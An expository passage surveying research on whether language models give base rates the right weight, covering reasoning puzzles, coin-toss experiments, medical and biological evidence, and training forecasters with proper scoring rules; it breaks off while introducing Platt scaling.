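*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a run in which an agent started with a poor reference class and later found a better one. In 2025, after President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed, the agent had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display "Gulf of America" before July 1. Its first search led it to a base rate of under 1 percent for attempts to rename places, and it estimated 5 percent. It then read that the order was official and that Google Maps had already changed its label,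 and raised its estimate to 65 percent. It kept that estimate for seven more steps. Just before submitting, it considered that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which someone has to redraw by hand, and that such sites take one to three years to update. It submitted 28 percent, and the name did not appear in time. The other four runs missed the point about the maps, and the average of all five was 57 percent. The useful reference class was websites that are slow to update, and the agent found it only after nine steps of examining the details of the case.

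## Do language models give base rates the right weight?

The agent that forecast the WorldAtlas map had to find a base rate, decide whether it applied and weigh the news against it. A language model can do one of these steps well and another badly. In a puzzle like the cab problem, the prompt supplies every number and the model only has to combine them. When someone describes a cough and asks what it might be, the model has to recall a base rate or look one up. When someone shares laboratory results, it has to find the likelihood ratios too. Puzzles are the easiest of these tasks to grade, but a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can assess a cough or interpret laboratory results.

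### Puzzles that supply every number

By 2024 the largest models could solve most of the classic puzzles. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs from old psychology experiments, repeating each question 100 times. The base-rate neglect question came from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus never did, though it seldom gave the usual human answer either.

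Over all ten questions, the large newer-generation models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer rationally, and 24 points more likely than smaller models of their own generation. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. When Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors, the share of rational answers to these questions rose by only about 3 points.

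Textbooks print these puzzles with their solutions, so a model may have memorized the answers. A forecasting task in the same paper is harder to memorize. Six models saw a chart of 40 values from a random series and predicted the values that came next. Kelley's formula again gives the best prediction, with the persistence of the series in place of a test's reliability. If a fifth of any deviation carries over to the next step and the latest value is 50 above average, the next should be about 10 above average.

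When forecasting a series, people tend to overestimate persistence, so their forecasts move too little toward the average, which is a kind of base-rate neglect. The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) did the same. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the next value about right but made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. Oddly, they also made it on the next value when the prompt explained the kind of process that produced the series.

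All of these models are obsolete. Shao and colleagues tested current ones in October 2026 on 2,976 versions of their puzzle about correlated reports. In each version, a hidden fact has a stated prior probability of 25, 50 or 75 percent. Two sources each send three reports about it, and each report has a 65 percent chance of being right. The prompt also states how strongly errors in reports from the same source are correlated, so the model has enough information to calculate the exact answer. The table shows how much weight the models gave to three agreeing reports from one source, expressed as the equivalent number of independent reports.

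| | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.64 | 2.18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made almost no error. Claude Haiku 5.5 double counted, most of all when the three reports were exact copies, which it treated as worth 2.9 reports instead of 1. With a prior of 25 percent, three copies of one report justify an estimate of 38 percent, but Haiku's weighting would raise it to 67 percent.

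GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake, over-anchoring on the prior. It gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single report deserves. With a prior of 25 percent and a correlation of 0.3, the three reports should raise the estimate to 49 percent, but at Luna's weight they raise it only to 34 percent. The two good performers reasoned briefly before answering, while Haiku and Luna answered with reasoning switched off, so the gap in performance may have as much to do with reasoning as with the models themselves.

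Shao and colleagues also tested an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it exactly. When the reports were independent, this worsened the expected Brier score by 0.044, because the models had weighed the reports correctly before and now discarded useful evidence. With the instruction, Haiku's score improved by 0.030 when the reports were copies and worsened by about as much when they were independent. Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction, yet its score on the independent reports still improved by 0.014. Predicting these effects would have required first measuring how each model weighed the reports.

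### How many observations is a stated rate worth?

As the supplier example showed, a base rate should count as much as a certain number of cases. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many cases it counts as when language models make estimates. They told a model about 64 tosses of a coin, either by listing every toss or by giving the totals, and then added 16 new tosses. The further the new tosses move the model's estimate, the fewer tosses the old evidence must have counted as. It should count as 64 in either format.

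They did this with nine open-weight models (models anyone can download), ranging from 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. One way of asking was how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. When the models answered that question without reasoning, the 64 tosses counted as anywhere from 20 to 53 tosses if the prompt listed them, and from 9 to 151 if it gave totals.

| Model | 64 tosses listed | 64 tosses as totals |
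|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 |

For example, suppose 48 of the 64 old tosses were heads (75 percent), but only 4 of the 16 new ones were. The estimate should fall to 65 percent. A model that treats the old tosses as 151 estimates 70 percent, which is over-anchoring, and one that treats them as 9 estimates 43 percent, which is base-rate neglect. The largest models' weights were no closer to the correct 64 than the smallest models' were. Asking for the probability of heads on the next toss should make no difference, but it changed the weights again. Qwen3.5-397B then treated the old tosses as 25.

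This matters for any advisor that receives its base rates in a prompt, since they usually arrive as a total or a bare percentage. Li and colleagues also tested bare percentages on six of the models. When a source with a stated record of accuracy reported the chance of heads, five of the six gave its figure as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses, and Llama 3.1 8B didn't revise it at all. When the models were instructed to assume a probability, none of them revised their answer to the question about a hundred tosses. The strictest version of that prompt did include an instruction to disregard any observations. But a developer who writes "assume a base rate of 10 percent" probably wants the model to start from that figure and revise it, and the model may instead keep it whatever the evidence.

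Reasoning before answering solved the problem, at least for coin tosses. Three of the Qwen models that did so wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the sum. They gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a list or as totals. If a model miscounted, it based its answer on the wrong count. Li and colleagues also tested three commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave totals only 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave a list.

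So current reasoning models can usually combine numbers correctly when they have them, but most people who ask an advisor for a prediction don't supply any.

### Recalling a rate that nobody supplied

A language model can learn a base rate from text that states it, such as a medical reference that gives the number of cases per 100,000 people. It can also pick one up from how often writers mention two things together. But people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen, and doctors, for example, publish case reports about rare diseases because they are rare.

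Suppose a symptom comes from a common infection in 95 of 100 patients and from a rare disease in the other 5, but each case of the rare disease is 20 times as likely to be written about. The training text would then contain 100 mentions of the rare disease for every 95 of the infection. A model that took its rate from those mentions would put the chance of the rare disease at 51 percent instead of 5. Selective publication would have skewed the model's evidence before anyone asked it a question.

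Two medical studies offer some evidence that language models get base rates wrong. *Cross-Care* (2024) compared how often diseases appear alongside demographic groups in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with how common the diseases are in those groups in the United States. It also found that the rates implied by models' outputs were often far from the real ones. Travis Zack and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care*, asked GPT-4 to describe typical patients with various diseases. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it almost always described a Black patient. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, but by far less than those descriptions imply. Medical teaching cases have the same slant, so how often a disease and a group appear together in training text is a plausible cause, although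 neither study isolates it from other features of training.

Doctors also recall base rates badly, so a model can be quite wrong and still do better. Adam Rodman and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses Before and After Testing*, gave GPT-4 five short cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. One patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms, and the chance of a real urinary infection was at most about 1 percent. The clinicians' median estimate was 20 percent and GPT-4's was 26 percent.

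After a negative test result, GPT-4 was more accurate than the clinicians in all five cases. After a positive result, it was more accurate in two, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. A positive result multiplies the odds, so it also multiplies any error in the starting rate. If a test has a likelihood ratio of 10, someone who starts from 1 percent and applies Bayes' rule correctly will go to 9 percent, while someone who applies it just as correctly from 26 percent will go to 78 percent and may order treatment.

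GPT-4 is an old model and it worked from memory. A current model with a search tool can look up the rate, which removes much of the problem for diseases whose rates have been measured. Search helps less when the published record is selective, as in genetics. Catalogs of links between genes and traits list almost only significant links, because researchers rarely publish the others.

### Weighing real experimental results

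The most thorough test of how models weigh messy evidence is *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026). It uses 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, each of which an experiment had already settled. A third concern whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells, a third whether a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow, and a third whether a genetic variant influences a trait. The model sees up to 16 related results, but not the deciding experiment, and states the probability that the hypothesis holds.

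One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a certain gene in a cell line called SNU-1. The evidence included two experiments with the same drug and gene in other cells. In a line of lung cells the gene's activity fell, and in a line of skin cells it rose by about as much. The other results were a different drug that had no significant effect on the gene in SNU-1 and three irrelevant experiments. No formula gives the likelihood ratio of such a mixture. (The drug did increase the gene's activity in SNU-1.)

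Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, the open model Qwen3-30B, and three versions of Qwen3 that they trained themselves and named Ibis0. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the violence-risk studies, is here the chance that a true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a false one. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often hypotheses given that probability were true.

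| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 26 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 24 points |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 31 points |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 27 points |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 3 points |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 3 points |
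| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 7 points |

Given one true and one false hypothesis, both commercial models rated the true one higher about three times in four. Yet their Brier scores were worse than 0.25, the score for answering with the test's base rate of 50 percent every time. In this they resemble the forecaster who overreacted to the loan files. The exception was Claude Opus 5 on genetic variants, where it scored 0.202.

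### A reasonable base rate in the wrong place

The models' probabilities were mostly too low, which Igoe and colleagues describe as underconfidence, but this may partly reflect a sensible base rate. The researchers chose the test hypotheses so that half were true. In the raw data, only about 9 percent of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and cells need the gene in about 10 percent of gene and cell line pairs. Given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, a model that starts from 10 percent should answer 36 percent, while one that starts from the test's 50 percent should answer 83 percent.

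The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 33 points on drugs and 31 on essential genes, the two fields where true hypotheses are naturally rare. It was only 8 points on genetic variants, where the catalog is full of positive findings. GPT-5.6 Sol's errors follow the same order. The raw rates are far below 50 percent, though they are only a rough guide because the researchers left out some kinds of genes, including those that nearly all cells need.

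Igoe and colleagues told the models to use the real base rate, 50 percent, as their prior. Calibration improved only modestly and discrimination got worse, which suggests that a low starting point wasn't the whole problem. Replacing a prior of 10 percent with one of 50 percent multiplies the odds of every hypothesis by 9, which raises all the probabilities but leaves their order unchanged. Since the order got worse, the models can't simply have swapped one prior for the other and kept their reading of the evidence.

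A cruder correction worked much better. Igoe and colleagues fitted a formula that stretches and shifts the log-odds of the models' answers to match known outcomes for half of the hypotheses in each field, then applied it to the other half. GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score improved from 0.288 to 0.206 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.277 to 0.200. The models' rankings of the hypotheses barely changed, so the improvement came from rescaling the probabilities. The correction needs past outcomes from the same field, which a laboratory starting on something new doesn't have.

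### Do models overreact to each result?

A poor final probability can come from a bad initial probability or from bad updates. To examine the updates, Igoe and colleagues revealed the evidence one result at a time and asked for a new probability after each. The regression described earlier, with its weights a and b, requires a known likelihood ratio. Real experiments don't have one, so Igoe and colleagues used whether the hypotheses turned out to be true. Suppose a model gives two groups of hypotheses the same probability, and after the next result it doubles the odds for one group and leaves the odds for the other about the same. If its updates are the right size, the odds of being true should be twice as high in the first group as in the second.

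The update slope summarizes this comparison. A slope of 1 means the steps are the right size on average, a slope above 1 means they are too small, and a slope below 1 means they are too large. Suppose a model raises its estimate from 50 to 80 percent after reading one result, which multiplies the odds by 4. If its slope is 0.5, the result justified multiplying the odds by only 2 (the square root of 4), which gives an estimate of 67 percent.

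Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had the lowest, 0.13, so its steps in log-odds were about eight times too large. When it moved from 50 to 80 percent, for example, it should have moved only to about 55. Ibis0 without reasoning, the best of the trained models, had a slope of 0.89 and was the only model whose margin of error included 1. The slopes for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were between those two.

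Some of this apparent overreaction is noise. Most of the models state a slightly different probability each time they answer the same question, which pulls the slope toward zero. The slope also leaves out the steps where a model repeated its previous answer, as the best Ibis0 did 68 percent of the time. It avoided overreacting partly by not reacting to most results, which seems right when so many are inconclusive or irrelevant.

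The commercial models made large updates but moved little overall, which can happen when updates in opposite directions largely cancel out. After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5's odds had moved toward the truth by an average factor of only 1.4, enough to raise a probability from 50 percent to 58. Qwen3 without reasoning had moved by a factor of 2.7 but still had the worst Brier score of all.

The models also gave some kinds of evidence the wrong weight relative to others. Biologists had ranked the kinds of evidence by how directly they bear on a hypothesis. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight to broad summaries of all of a drug's effects in the target cells, and too little to measurements of the gene in question. All the models gave too little weight to evidence from drugs that work by the same mechanism as the target drug. On genetic variants, all the models disagreed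 with the biologists in the same direction, so the biologists' ranking may be wrong there.

### What training on outcomes changed

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on the 96,000 hypotheses by rewarding each answer according to its Brier score, a proper scoring rule. Without reasoning, the model's Brier score improved from 0.334 to 0.193 and its calibration error fell from 31 points to 3. It also ranked hypotheses better than either commercial model, though it began well behind them.

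Reasoning made the trained model slightly worse (0.207), whereas it had corrected large errors in the coin experiments. The tasks differ in that a model can count coin tosses on the page, but no calculation shows how much weight to give a result in lung cells when judging stomach cells.

For the third version, the classifier, Igoe and colleagues replaced the part of the network that produces words with one that produces a single probability, and trained it on a different proper scoring rule. It had the best Brier score and the best AUROC, but an update slope of only 0.41, so good final forecasts don't guarantee sensible updates. On genetic variants, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73 percent before seeing any evidence, and 16 results added only 5 percentage points. The high starting probability probably comes partly from variants that lie close together on a chromosome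 and carry nearly the same signal, so that a training example can reveal a test answer.

Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the fields and tested it on the third to see whether the skill carried over.

| Field left out of training | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 86% | 10% | 0.254 |
| Essential genes | 64% | 0% | 0.234 |
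| Genetic variants | 58% | −7% | 0.299 |

The middle columns compare the gain with the gain from training on all three fields. Most of the improvement in calibration carried over to the new field, but almost none of the improvement in discrimination did. The model beat a constant forecast of 50 percent only on essential genes. It had learned how confident to be in general, but not which evidence matters in a field it wasn't trained on.

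Even the calibration may hold up less well in other settings than it appears to. Half the hypotheses were true in all three fields, so a model that learned only to center its answers on 50 percent would seem well calibrated in each of them. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In a laboratory where one hypothesis in ten is true, such a model should say 10 percent when it says 50, and 31 percent when it says 80. It would have learned the test's base rate from its training and would be too optimistic almost everywhere else.

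### Does a model act on the probability it states?

All of these experiments measure a model's stated probability, but models increasingly make decisions too, and those decisions may reflect a different probability. Suppose missing a fault costs nine times as much as a needless inspection, so an agent should inspect whenever the chance of a fault is above 10 percent. If a model puts the chance at 5 percent and orders the inspection anyway, either the decision isn't based on that estimate or the model weighs the costs differently. An experimenter can tell which by varying the stated costs and seeing where the decision changes.

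The coin experiments contain a simple version of this gap. Li and colleagues compared a model's stated estimate of the probability of heads with the probability it assigned to heads when continuing the sequence of tosses. These should be equal, but in Llama 3.1 8B they were almost unrelated. When the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses rose from 25 to 75 percent, the probability of heads in the model's continuation rose by 37 points, but its stated estimate rose by only 1. When the prompt reported a rate instead of listing tosses, the estimate changed with that rate but the continuation did not. In the larger models, both answers depended on the same evidence. Someone who put a base rate in the smaller model's prompt and then asked the model to state it would have wrongly concluded that the model was using it.

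Igoe and colleagues found a related gap in a more practical task, in which models chose which experiment to look at next to learn the most about a hypothesis. They measured the information gained in bits, where one bit settles a question that began at 50 percent. A random choice gained 0.023 bits on average. No model that simply named an experiment gained more than 0.062 bits, and the well-calibrated Ibis0 did no better than the others. When a program instead used the Ibis0 classifier's probabilities under various possible results to calculate which experiment would be most informative, the gain was 0.155 bits.

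So good probabilities led to good choices only when a program did the calculation with them. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because Igoe and colleagues measured every gain with the same classifier that had guided the program's choices. On a fairer measure, the final probability assigned to the true answer, the program beat Claude Opus 5 only slightly.

### Where each error appears

Ignoring a stated base rate outright is mostly a problem in older and smaller models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not make this error when they had all the numbers and could reason briefly. Double counting, which has much the same effect, still occurs in Claude Haiku 5.5 when reasoning is switched off.

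Over-anchoring depends more on how the model receives the base rate. GPT-6 Luna gave too much weight to a stated prior when it answered without reasoning, and several Qwen models gave a summary of 64 cases the weight of 100 or more. PaLM 2 may also have over-anchored when its instructions took it through past events before it made a forecast.

Models typically overreact to real evidence, where nobody supplies the likelihood ratios. Every model that Igoe and colleagues tested did so to some degree, including the two commercial ones. Those two also started with probabilities that were too low for the test, probably because they reflected how rarely such hypotheses hold in practice. Telling these models to stay closer to the base rate might have made them update less, but it would have kept them near a starting point that was wrong for these hypotheses.

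## How can a model be trained to balance the two?

Igoe and colleagues trained their small model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. They scored the attempts with the Brier score; a more obvious choice would have reinforced the wrong behavior.

When developers train a model on mathematics and coding, they usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose they use the same reward for predicting whether a restaurant will survive, and the evidence supports a 60 percent chance that it will. A model that always answers "survive" earns 0.6 on average, while one that answers "survive" 60 percent of the time and "close" the rest earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of answering "survive" toward 100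 percent. *SanSi* (2026) says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". If the model also states a confidence, the reward doesn't depend on it, so training does nothing to keep the stated number accurate.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, saw this happen when they trained a small Qwen3 model to answer open questions about the news, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and to state the probability that its answer was right. They graded it on a version of the Brier score where higher is better. When they rewarded accuracy alone, the model's score was negative, which is worse than the 0 it would have got by always stating zero confidence.

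A proper scoring rule fixes this because the model earns the most by giving honest probabilities. *SanSi* gets the same effect by subtracting the probability the model gave its answer from the reward. A right answer that the model gave a 60 percent probability then earns 0.4, and a wrong answer that it gave 40 percent loses 0.4. On average, an answer earns its true probability of being right minus the probability the model gave it, so training stops changing the model's probabilities once the two match.

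### Learning from questions that have resolved

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 7,076 questions made from news events. One asked whether the Trump administration would announce before March 1, 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50 percent tariffs on Indian imports. The model received only articles published by January 15, reasoned about them and stated a probability. A separate system used later articles to determine the outcome, and a program scored the forecast.

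Training uses events that are already over, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. But developers must keep later news away from the model, which is difficult, or it will learn to look for the answer. Over 40 percent of the questions Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer, and training on questions with such leaks made the model's forecasts worse.

A single outcome can't show what the right probability was, so training compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the true chance is 20 percent and the model estimates 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent in four attempts. Each attempt's score is its negative Brier score, and its advantage is that score minus the average of the four.

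| Stated probability | Advantage if it doesn't happen | Advantage if it happens | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.115 | −0.285 | +0.035 |
| 20% | +0.085 | −0.115 | +0.045 |
| 30% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.235 | +0.365 | −0.115 |

On any single question, training rewards an extreme attempt most, either the 10 percent forecast if the event doesn't occur or the 60 percent forecast if it does. The honest 20 percent forecast earns the highest reward only on average over many similar questions, and only by a small margin, so the method needs thousands of questions.

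### An agent that also has to find the evidence

*AlphaBet* applies the method to an agent that searches for its own evidence. The researchers started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, and trained it on 1,028 later events from Polymarket. The agent forecast each event on about four dates, making 16 attempts per date. In each attempt, it could search and read only the news available by that date, and it could run calculations before giving each possible outcome a probability. The researchers scored every attempt against the event's final outcome.

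They compare the agent with an ideal forecaster who has read everything published by the forecast date. The agent's expected shortfall splits into an information gap, from evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, from evidence it found but weighed wrongly. For example, suppose the full record supports 80 percent for half of a set of questions and 40 percent for the other half, but the agent's articles don't show which questions belong to which half. Its best forecast is then 60 percent for every question, and the information gap adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score. If it forecasts 90 percent for every question instead, the reporting gap adds another 0.09.

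The test used 230 events from March to May 2026. When an event has several possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared error for each, so it runs from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome an equal chance scored 0.771. Training improved the agent's score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624 with the same tools. The agent was still well behind the market, and typically gave the actual outcome about a third less probability than the market price did.

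To see which gap had narrowed, the researchers saved the articles the agent found before and after training, then had both versions of the model forecast from each set without searching.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of them improved it by about 0.06. More than half of that 0.06 appeared even when the model had no articles. Without articles, the untrained model did worse than it would have by giving every outcome an equal chance, while the trained model did about as well. Apparently, much of what it learned was to avoid favoring an outcome before it had any evidence.

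Training on forecasts from several dates per event also helped. An agent trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. The difference was largest, 0.072, for forecasts more than two weeks ahead, and only 0.017 for those within three days of the outcome. Early forecasts have the least evidence, so a sensible starting probability should matter most for them. However, the agent trained on more dates also had nearly four times as many different forecasts to learn from.

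Training that covers only the reporting gap can widen the other gap. When the researchers trained the same model with Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies the articles, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. Its score on Forecast-Dojo worsened to 0.765, though it improved on another benchmark.

### A common step that teaches the wrong probability

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most widely used way to compare attempts, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts easy and hard problems on the same scale, but for forecasts, the standard deviation depends on the outcome of the event being forecast.

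In the table of four attempts, the standard deviation is 0.139 if the event doesn't happen and 0.239 if it does. Dividing by these numbers reduces the relative weight of the less likely outcome. The average advantage becomes 0.43 for saying 10 percent and 0.39 for saying 20 percent, so training now pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

*AlphaBet* gives a formula for the probability that this version of GRPO teaches when there are many attempts. Divide the true probability of each outcome by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the attempts cluster near the true 20 percent. A small change in the stated probability changes the score by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times as much if the event happens, and by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 times as much if it doesn't. The standard deviations are in the same proportion, so the target is

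(0.2/1.6) / (0.2/1.6 + 0.8/0.4) = 0.125/2.125 ≈ 6%

This target is local, meaning it moves with the attempts. Once they cluster near 6 percent, the same formula gives a target of about 1.5 percent. When the true probability is 80 percent, the estimates drift the other way, toward 94 percent and beyond. An advisor trained like this would treat uncommon events as almost impossible, which could easily be mistaken for over-anchoring on a low base rate.

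In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already found that GRPO made models highly overconfident on yes-or-no outcomes, while two methods without the division left them well calibrated. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast, depending on how the scores vary. In *AlphaBet*'s experiments, it made forecasts too extreme and worsened their scores, but the agent picked the winning outcome about as often as before. Leaving out the division fixes the problem, but a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed it.

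### When the model settles on the base rate

Training can also make a model rely too heavily on base rates. A model that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one case from another. As long as the evidence is hard to use, though, this may be the best the model can do.

Suppose 20 percent of the events in training happen, and the model can't yet predict which ones. An attempt that departs from 20 percent by 15 points in a random direction adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier penalty, so training discourages departures before the model has learned to make good ones. Once all its attempts at a question give 20 percent, it no longer makes the departures it would need to learn from. The attempts all get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

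The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage this, but clear published cases are scarce. The closest is in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025). Levy trained small Qwen models on resolved questions and let them consult old versions of Wikipedia pages. The models consistently settled on 50 percent for every question, which is even less informative than the true share of "yes" outcomes.

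Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes and tested the idea with school arithmetic problems whose answers were between 25 and 75. One model trained on the answers themselves, and another trained on weighted coin tosses, so that an answer of 30 became "yes" 30 percent of the time. The model trained on answers got about 75 percent of the problems right, the one trained on coin tosses about 65 percent, and a third, rewarded only for the format of its answer, 67.5 percent. In October 2026 Levy added that these outcome-based experiments had kept the division by the standard deviation, which weakens them. But that division pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, so it doesn't obviously explain a collapse to 50.

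The experiment by Turtel and colleagues shows a much milder version. They trained the same model with five different proper scoring rules. The table gives the results for three of these rules on 965 new questions.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 11.0 points | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 4.3 points | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.7 points | 0.751 |
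| Beta(8,8), which stresses forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 points | 0.737 |

Always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.204, so none of these models had collapsed into doing that. But training improved their calibration far more than their ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The trained models also moved toward low probabilities, which suits a set of questions where only 27 percent resolved "yes". They seem to have learned more about how high their forecasts should be in general than about which events were likelier. The choice of scoring rule also mattered, even though all five rules reward honest forecasts. However, most of the rules had only one training run, so small differences between them may be luck.

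On open-ended questions, a bonus for right answers can make a model guess more often. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model with their version of the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40 percent of the time. Under that score, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right, stated with 5 percent confidence, has an expected reward of only 0.0025, while "Unknown" earns 0. Adding a bonus of 1 for a right answer raises the expected reward for the guess to 0.0525. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. With the bonus, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent, and accuracy rose. This method doesn't carry over to yes-or-no questions, where the whole answer is the probability, and Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score alone for those.

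A developer can also train a model on a less noisy target than the outcome. Levy had more success training models to match Polymarket prices. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, matched prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model of the time. However, a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes, and few of the questions people ask an advisor have a market price.

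### Copying an ideal Bayesian

If someone can calculate the right probability, a model can learn from it directly. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried this in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026). Their main task was to recommend flights to a simulated traveler without knowing how much the traveler cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. The model saw the traveler choose one of three flights in each of several rounds and had to predict the next choice. Ordinary language models improved little after the first round, though they should have kept learning about the traveler's preferences.

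Qiu and colleagues wrote a program that applied Bayes' rule to the same choices and trained language models to copy its predictions. This worked better than training them on the traveler's actual choices, although the program was often wrong in the early rounds. What the models learned also helped them recommend hotels and products.

The program makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than one who is always right because its predictions reflect how much the evidence supports. After one round, nobody can know what the traveler will pick, so a teacher who always does can't show the model how much to infer from that round. Learning from the program can also require much less data. In the cab problem, a model that learned only from outcomes would need about 100 similar accidents to estimate the 41 percent chance with a standard error of 5 points, while an ideal Bayesian can calculate it without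 observing any.

The method only works for tasks simple enough that someone can write down the prior and the likelihoods, which rules out most news forecasting. The model also copies the teacher's prior. If the teacher assumes that all tastes are equally common, but most real travelers just want the cheapest flight, the model will learn correctly from each traveler's choices but start from the wrong prior.

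### Leaving the arithmetic to another program

Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, use a separate program, not the language model, to calculate probabilities. Their medical system, MoBayes, has a table listing the base rate of each disease and how often each symptom occurs with it. The language model turns what the patient says into a finding with a level of confidence, so "I think I had a fever" counts for less than a plain yes. The program then applies Bayes' rule and picks the question that should be most informative. It gives a diagnosis once one disease passes a set probability and otherwise gives none.

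With the small GPT-5.4-nano as its language model, MoBayes correctly diagnosed 82 of 100 simulated patients. The best competing method using the same language model, which prompted it to reason in Bayesian steps, got 60 right. In a comparison on 50 patients, MoBayes got 78 percent right, against 60 percent for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone. On another benchmark, based on medical exam questions, MoBayes got 70 of 100 right and the best competitor got 80.

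The first two results make the system look better than it is, because its table came from about a million records in the same artificial dataset as the test patients. Its base rates and likelihoods were bound to be close to right. Kesmen and colleagues therefore also had a leading language model write the table from its own knowledge. When a cheaper model using that table gave a diagnosis, it was about as accurate as the leading model alone. This is a fairer test, though the leading model also invented the patients.

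MoBayes can't diagnose a disease that is missing from its table, and it ignores anything a patient volunteers beyond the question asked. It also treats symptoms as independent once the disease is known. Fever and chills often come together, so the program will count some evidence twice.

A separate program can only be as accurate as the likelihoods it uses, and nobody has a table of likelihoods for news. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, explicit updates did worse than the agent's own judgment. They did even worse when a language model was asked directly for the likelihood ratio, because its answers were inflated and often moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

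### Correcting the probabilities afterward

The cheapest route leaves the model alone and adjusts what it says. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers to past forecasts and outcomes:

corrected log-odds = A × stated log-odds + B

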